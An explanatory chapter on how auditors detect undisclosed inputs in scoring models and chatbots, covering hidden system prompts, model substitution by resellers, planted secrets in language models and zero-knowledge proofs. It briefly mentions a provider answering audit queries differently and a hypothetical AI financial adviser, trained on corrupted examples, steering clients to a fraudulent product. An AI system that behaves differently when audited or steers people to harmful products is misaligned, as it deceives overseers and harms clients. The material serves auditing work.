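*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) used chosen inputs to distinguish between two explanations for how Facebook delivers ads. An advertiser chooses the audience, budget and content of an ad, and Facebook decides who in that audience sees it. Ads with pictures of bodybuilding reached mostly men, and ads with pictures of cosmetics reached mostly women. Facebook might have learned from viewers' clicks whom to show each ad to, or its software might have analysed the pictures.

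The researchers took five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women. They made a second version of each that was 98% transparent, so users saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. They added five blank images and ran all 25 ads at the same time, with the same text, link and bidding strategy.

When the target audience was everyone in the United States, the ads with pictures aimed at men reached an audience that was about 60% men, and those with pictures aimed at women reached one that was about 45% men. The transparent versions showed the same gap, with no detectable difference from the visible ones. People could not see the transparent pictures, so Facebook's software must have been responding to the image file. Ali and colleagues do not claim to know how it did so.

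With a smaller audience, the gap was only about four percentage points, roughly 43% against 39%. The researchers required a difference of at least 2.576 standard errors, the 1% significance level, and checked that their results survived a Bonferroni correction. A four-point gap needs about 2,000 viewers in each group to reach 2.576 standard errors.

The researchers also had to hold the budget fixed, because it affected who saw the ads too. In an earlier experiment with identical ads, the audience was over 55% men at very low daily budgets and under 45% men at high ones. If the budget had varied, they could have mistaken its effect for an effect of the picture.

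A Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept that the company had been looking at its ad delivery system and was "exploring more changes". The comment did not address the transparent pictures. Northeastern University's *Facebook's ad delivery system still discriminates by race, gender, age* reports a follow-up study done after Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by race, gender or age, though ad delivery could still favour particular groups.

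### Hidden instructions and documents in chatbots

The company that runs a chatbot often adds text to the user's message before the model answers. This text can include a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, and passages from a private document store. Any of this text that the company does not disclose is an undisclosed input.

Repeating the same query is a poor way to find a hidden instruction, because the answers may vary at random and the same instruction may accompany every message. An auditor can instead compare the chatbot with reference chatbots whose instructions and documents she knows.

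Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) developed a method for this in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*. In one experiment, they gave a Mistral language model 100 system prompts, 50 of which contained an extra sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. The task was to identify those 50 prompts from the model's answers alone.

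The researchers put the same questions to every chatbot and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the distance between each pair of chatbots, averaged over the questions. They used these distances to train a classifier to separate chatbots with the extra sentence from those without it, then applied it to chatbots that were not used in training.

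Another experiment involved 120 chatbots for an imaginary company. Some could read only public documents, while others could also read restricted files on finance, staff or both. The researchers used the reference chatbots to estimate which questions were informative. The classifier made almost no errors with ten questions rated informative, but was still wrong more than 10% of the time with about 20 rated uninformative.

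The number of questions needed can be calculated in the same way as the number of contexts in a replicate test. Suppose a single kind of difference separates the two classes, and a fraction ρ of questions reveals nothing about it. Then m randomly chosen questions all fail to reveal it with probability ρᵐ. If ρ is 70%, nine questions all fail about 4% of the time. Helm and colleagues prove a bound of this form on the chance that classification does no better than guessing. Their bound also has a second term that shrinks only as the number of reference chatbots grows, so asking more questions cannot make up for having too few chatbots.

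This is a test for a suspected input, like the added-variable test on recorded data. The auditor must already have an idea of the hidden instruction's content to build the reference chatbots. A classifier with only two classes will assign a chatbot to one of them even if the chatbot has some entirely different instruction. In each experiment, the tested chatbots ran on the same underlying model as the references, but an auditor of a commercial chatbot may not know which model it uses.

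*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a reseller uses the model it claims to use, since it might charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one. The auditor first asks the official model about obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions it answers consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. She then asks the reseller's service the same questions and counts the answers that differ from the official model's. If there are more differences than the official model's own inconsistency would explain, she concludes that the reseller's service differs from the official one.

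In tests on 16 commercial services, Fang and colleagues' method detected all 155 substitutions of a model that was cheaper or in the same price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. It also flagged 7 of 28 services on six real platforms. The researchers designed it to tolerate changes in the system prompt, so a pass is not evidence that a chatbot has no hidden instructions.

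Fang and colleagues use a permutation test to detect a reseller that substitutes the cheaper model for only some requests. Each request contains up to ten questions, and a single model answers all of them, so the test treats the whole request as one observation. In simulations, it detected the substitution 95% of the time when the reseller diverted as few as 15% of requests.

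## What outputs alone cannot tell apart

If a hidden input stays fixed across queries, or is fully determined by the declared inputs, no analysis of the outputs can show that it exists. Describing a second program that uses only the declared inputs and would have produced the same data is enough to prove this for a given set of data. The auditor then cannot tell from the data which of the two programs the company runs.

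### Three hidden inputs that leave no trace

**An input that never changes.** Suppose the company's program computes f(X, Z), and Z equals z₀ in every query the auditor sends. Define

g(x) = f(x, z₀).

Suppose the company's program returns f(x, z₀), where x is the declared inputs and z₀ is an undisclosed input that stays fixed during testing. A program g that uses only x can return the same number for every query, so sending more queries of this kind does not help tell the two programs apart.

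A lender might ask applicants for their name and income, then fetch their credit file from a credit bureau. If an auditor applies under her own name with 1,000 different incomes, the lender fetches the same file each time. She learns how the lender's score depends on income for someone with her credit history, but not whether credit history affects the score. Invented names don't help if the lender finds no file for any of them, because the credit information still doesn't vary.

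Comparing two real people's results can reveal more than looking at one person's. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained that his credit limit on the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the spouses who complained typically had different credit scores, and sometimes only one had a mortgage in their own name. Comparing two spouses' limits could show that something besides their shared finances affected the limit, but not what it was.

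Even when a company explains a decision, users cannot tell from that explanation alone whether the model used undisclosed inputs. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, call a model legitimate if changing the features it should ignore never changes its decision, which is equivalent to the disclosed list of inputs being complete. They proved that a single decision and its explanation are always compatible with some legitimate model. Users can find a contradiction only by comparing the answers to several requests.

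**An input that the declared inputs determine.** Suppose Z = h(X) in every case the auditor sees. Define

g(x) = f(x, h(x)).

This program also uses only declared inputs and gives the same outputs.

For example, suppose a lender declares income and postcode as its model's inputs. The model uses a table to convert each postcode to a risk band, then adds points for the band. A model that assigned the same points directly to each postcode would give identical scores, so even millions of records could not reveal the table. If the lender wrote the table itself and never changes it, the band is only a transformation of the postcode. If a data supplier revises the table every quarter using local default rates, those rates are an undisclosed input. The same postcode can then get different scores in different quarters, which looks to an outsider like a change of model version.

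Chosen queries can't separate the band from the postcode, because the program looks up the band for queries too. They do help when two inputs are linked only in the records. Suppose every recorded applicant under 25 used the lender's phone app and everyone else used its website. A penalty for using the app and a penalty for being young would give the same recorded scores, but an auditor can tell them apart by submitting a 40-year-old's application through the app.

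When cases with the same declared inputs have different outputs, the distribution of outputs cannot show whether the model uses an undisclosed input or a random draw. Let F(y|x) be the share of cases with declared inputs x whose output is at most y. A program can draw a random number U, uniformly between 0 and 1, and return the smallest y for which F(y|x) is at least U. Its output is then at most y with probability F(y|x), as in the data. Conversely, a company can replace any random draw with a customer characteristic that has the same distribution and is unrelated to the declared inputs.

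Suppose one shop charges $10 or $12 at random, with equal probability. Another charges $12 to returning customers, who make up half of its customers, and $10 to the rest. Their sales records would look alike to someone who doesn't know which customers are returning. If a company's documentation allows for random prices, the spread of prices alone cannot contradict it.

Repeated queries can distinguish these two shops. If one customer asks for the price ten times, the first shop will almost certainly quote both prices, while the second will quote the same price every time. But a shop that picked a random price once for each customer and stored it would also quote that customer the same price every time, which is why the Instacart study could not prove that the company assigned its price groups at random.

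Apparent randomness can also come from an undisclosed input that nobody intended. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a language model can answer the same prompt differently because the server processes it in a batch with other users' requests. The size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round as they add, the order can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab who call varying server load the primary reason that nearly all language model services give inconsistent answers. Other users' traffic is therefore an undisclosed input, though few customers would object to it.

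All three proofs assume that the substitute program is consistent with the documentation. If the lender documents a straight line in income and the substitute g is a curve, the data can rule out the line but not the claim that income is the only input. In Wooldridge's argument about RESET, the average output stays on a straight line, so the data cannot rule out a documented linear shape either.

### Outputs without inputs

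An auditor who has only a list of scores can test even less. If no two applicants have the same income, a function of income that gives the lowest score to the lowest income, the next score to the next income, and so on would produce exactly the scores on her list. In the running example, with a neighbourhood index independent of income, the scores are normally distributed with mean 50 and variance 125. A program that ignored neighbourhood and computed 50 + 11.18X would produce scores with the same distribution.

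From outputs alone, the auditor can refute the documentation only if it limits which outputs are possible. Suppose the lender says its score depends only on three yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant owns a home, has a job and has repaid an earlier loan. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and a deterministic program gives one score for each, so it can produce at most eight different scores. If she finds a ninth, the claim is false, and she doesn't need to know any applicant's answers to show this.

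This counting test can detect more if the documentation is more specific. Suppose the lender also says that each "yes" adds 10 points to a starting score of zero. The only possible scores are then 0, 10, 20 and 30. If the program secretly adds 5 points for some applicants, it can produce eight different scores: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35. These contradict the points formula, but they would not contradict documentation that only listed the three inputs, because three yes/no answers allow up to eight scores.

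The auditor must count the possible inputs correctly. If applicants can leave questions blank, each question has three possible answers and the limit is 27. If the records cover two model versions, the limit doubles. The test has no power when the only possible outputs are approval and refusal. It has little power if the lender declares an input with thousands of possible values, such as income in whole euros.

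Facts about the applicants can also constrain how the scores are distributed. Suppose the only declared input is home ownership, and 60% of applicants own their homes. A deterministic score must either split the applicants 60/40 or give everyone the same score. If 1,000 scores split evenly between two values, the difference from 60% is more than six standard errors.

### How much a finite search can rule out

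Suppose an auditor wants to use queries to show that a program never departs from its published formula. Suppose also that there are finitely many points to test, each a combination of declared inputs and context fields. If she leaves even one point untested, a program that departs from the formula only there would have given her the same answers as one that always follows it. She must therefore query every point to be certain. Casper and colleagues state more generally that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

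Random queries can often miss rare departures. Suppose the program departs from its formula at 100 points in a million, and the auditor queries 10,000 different points at random. She has a 99% chance of missing any given departure and about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing all 100. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, she needs about 29,500 queries. If there is only one such point, she needs 950,000.

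Testing every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical. Thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations, which would take over three years to test at ten queries a second. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that query rate limits may keep auditors from getting statistically significant results.

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) measured how often a partial search misses a leak. They planted secrets in language models and tested every prompt in sets of 4,096 prompts each, so they knew exactly which prompts revealed a secret. In 30 pairs of a secret and a model, at least one prompt revealed the secret. An auditor who tried 256 prompts chosen at random would have found no leak in 41% of these pairs on average. Since 256 is a sixteenth of 4,096, she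 would have about a 94% chance of missing a leak that occurs on only one prompt, and about a 52% chance of missing one that occurs on ten.

Feng and Stiller also proved that certifying that a general program has no leaks is co-NP-complete, even with the program's full description. No method can do this quickly for all such programs unless P = NP, although checking a known leak is easy.

A guarantee can also come from the program's structure. If a program has no way to receive a neighbourhood index, the index cannot directly affect any score, and the auditor doesn't need to search for its effect. But to know this, she has to see how the program receives its data.

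### Other explanations for a rejection

When the data contradict the documentation, a hidden input is only one possible cause. The table gives a check for each of six others.

| Other explanation | Check | Result if this explanation is right | Result if a hidden input is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of model version | Send the same set of queries every day | Scores change on a particular date | Scores differ between contexts on the same day |
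| Rounding of the score | Compare the gaps with the rounding unit | No gap exceeds half a unit | Some gaps may be larger |
| A cap on income or on the score | Repeat queries above the cap from different contexts | Replicates agree | Replicates differ |
| Treatment of missing values | Repeat the test on complete cases | The contradiction disappears | It remains |
| Data entry errors | Correct the records using the values the program received | The contradiction disappears | It remains |
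| Random draws | Repeat a query many times from one context | Outputs differ | Outputs agree, but differ between contexts |

The third and sixth checks work only if the hidden input varies between contexts and stays fixed within each one. None of the checks is conclusive alone, since a program can both cap incomes and use a hidden input.

Outsiders can't easily rule out a version change, because they usually have only the version label that the provider reports. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the version, configuration and retrieved data that produced it.

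Rounding the inputs can also cause larger gaps than the table suggests. If the lender rounded X to the nearest whole number before computing 50 + 10X, scores could differ from the formula's values by up to 5 points. The auditor can find this by raising the income in small steps and looking for jumps in the score.

Sentinel codes, special numbers that stand for missing values, can distort results. *ZK-SR117* (2026) reports that one in American mortgage data distorted a fairness statistic, the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose the lender's formula is right, but 1% of applicants gave no income. The program treats them as average earners and gives them 50 points, while the auditor's file records their income as X = 10. The auditor's estimated slope falls from 10 to about 5. Unlike the random measurement errors discussed earlier, this error is easy to find, because a plot shows a group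 of impossible incomes.

The program may handle missing values in a way that isn't documented. To find out what it does with a blank income, the auditor can leave the income blank and then look for an actual income that gives the same score.

All the checks that use queries assume that the program treats the auditor like anyone else, and a provider could answer audit queries differently.

### Access that settles the question

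**Input logs** record the values the program received for each case. They would include both the credit file and the income the applicant entered. If two logged cases have the same declared inputs but different scores, the auditor can see which other fields differ. This works only if the logs cover every field and the company has kept them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the full text a language model receives, including its system prompt and retrieved documents, is usually lost with the request unless the operator records it. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging, so such records should become more common.

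An input schema lists the fields a program accepts. If neighbourhood is not in the schema and the program looks nothing up elsewhere, it cannot use neighbourhood directly. But the schema does not show what the program looks up. For example, a program can fetch a credit file using only an applicant's name. The auditor therefore also needs a list of the program's outside data sources.

**Code** shows these look-ups. If the auditor can also run the code, she can hold the declared inputs fixed and change Z herself, which directly tests whether Z meets the definition of an undisclosed input. For a machine-learning model, she needs the trained weights too, because the program may read a field that has no effect on the model's output. She also has to confirm that the company deployed the version she examined.

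**Retraining without the suspected input** can help if the auditor has the training data. If she retrains the model on only the declared inputs and gets exactly the same model, the suspected input made no difference to it. A difference is harder to interpret, because training often involves random steps. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, note that even rounding can make training results vary between types of hardware. She should also retrain several times with the suspected input, to see how much the scores vary between runs. If the model is equally accurate without the suspected input, that is weak evidence that the original didn't use it, because other inputs may have taken its place.

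Records can add information about how a decision was made, as they did in the Apple Card investigation. The New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants. For each person who complained, Goldman Sachs identified the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, debts and missed payments. The couples had lacked this kind of information. The department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, but it did not set out to check a list of inputs.

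Outside audits of leading AI systems had mostly relied on black-box access when Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024. One of their objections was that auditors with only this access cannot study a system's components separately, such as an input filter and the model behind it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) connect the strength of a conclusion to the level of access, using a hypothetical AI financial adviser that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. With the weights and training data, the model's provider traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm that uses the model reaches a conclusion with medium confidence from logs and prompts. A regulator with only inputs and outputs can show that the behaviour is systematic, but not whether it comes from the model or from what the model received. The regulator would have the same difficulty with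 a suspected undisclosed input.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on the system and take the company's statements largely at face value. They cannot detect intentional concealment or gaps between documentation and actual practice. An incomplete list of inputs is one such gap. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and check that the model they examine is the one the company deployed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the first level costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the second roughly $1 million or more. They say the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, and they consider the fourth level infeasible today. A lender's scoring model is much smaller than the systems they have in mind, so auditing it should cost less.

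### Proofs supplied by the model owner

A company may be able to prove facts about its model without showing the model. It first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the company from substituting another one later. It can then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an auditor verify a statement about the model without learning anything else.

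*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for an insurer. With each decision, the insurer proves that it computed the result from the customer's input using the committed model. If the model receives only that input, no account data, device or location can have affected the result. This rules out even a hidden input that never varies, which replicate queries cannot do.

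The proof covers only what its statement specifies. If the statement lets the insurer add private data, such as a credit file, the proof can be valid even if the customer never learns what the file contains. A committed model could also contain a table of risk bands for every postcode. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a bank that proves its credit scores came from the declared model and an approved set of input data. An auditor checking a list of inputs would also need to know which fields the approved data contain.

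Model owners can also prove facts about training. Melissaris and colleagues developed a way to prove that a model came from running XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on a committed data set. For 100 trees trained on data about roughly 30,000 credit card customers, the proof took about 22 minutes on a fast network and required exchanging 61 GB of data. The proof hides the data and the model, but the number of features is one of the protocol's parameters. If a lender declares 22 numerical inputs but proves that it trained on 23 features, an auditor has good reason to ask about the extra one.

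*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more flexible system, ZkAudit. The company commits to its training data and weights, and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask the company to compute any function of the data and weights and prove the answer. For instance, an auditor could ask whether any decision tree uses the neighbourhood column.

These methods are practical mainly for small models. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that proofs for the largest models are still far too slow and expensive for commercial use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) suggests using secure hardware instead, in which a protected part of a processor certifies which program it ran. The auditor then has to trust the hardware, but the company does not have to compute a mathematical proof.

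An auditor may also accept a claim about how often something happens, for example that changing the neighbourhood alters at most 1% of scores. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) show how the model's owner can run most of the evaluations needed to support such a claim. To distinguish rates that differ by g, the owner evaluates on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor rechecks on the order of 1/g. For a difference of one percentage point, that is about 10,000 cases for the owner and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors. The auditor must be able to evaluate her cases independently, and the company must not change the model during the audit. This method can limit how often the neighbourhood changes a score, but it cannot show that it never does.

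A valid proof does not remove the need for good test data. Luck and colleagues found that a certified property may fail on new data.

### The case for limiting access

Companies can have good reasons to withhold some information. A competitor could copy a published scoring formula, and applicants who knew it could adjust their answers to raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. Le Merrer and Trédan recognise protecting business secrets and preventing such manipulation as motives for hiding features. Input logs are also sensitive because they contain applicants' incomes, debts and missed payments. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law restricts access to some data, and that an auditor who works for competing companies might pass information between them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit,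 partly because it carries fewer of these risks than deeper access.

These reasons count more against publication than against confidential inspection. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Similarly, under European law, a company that claims trade secrecy must still show the material to an authority or court. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that a country may not have a general rule excluding a person's right of access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

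According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the AI Act, have full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems, as far as their tasks require it. They can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or been insufficient. The article does not give independent auditors these powers.

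An auditor can check a list of inputs without seeing the most sensitive material. A schema, a list of outside data sources and logs for a sample of cases, with names removed, would often be enough to find an undeclared field. She would need the weights or the formula only if she had to establish whether the model used that field. Where a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences. The safest such inference is that nobody outside the company has verified the list, since a refusal is not evidence of any particular hidden input.
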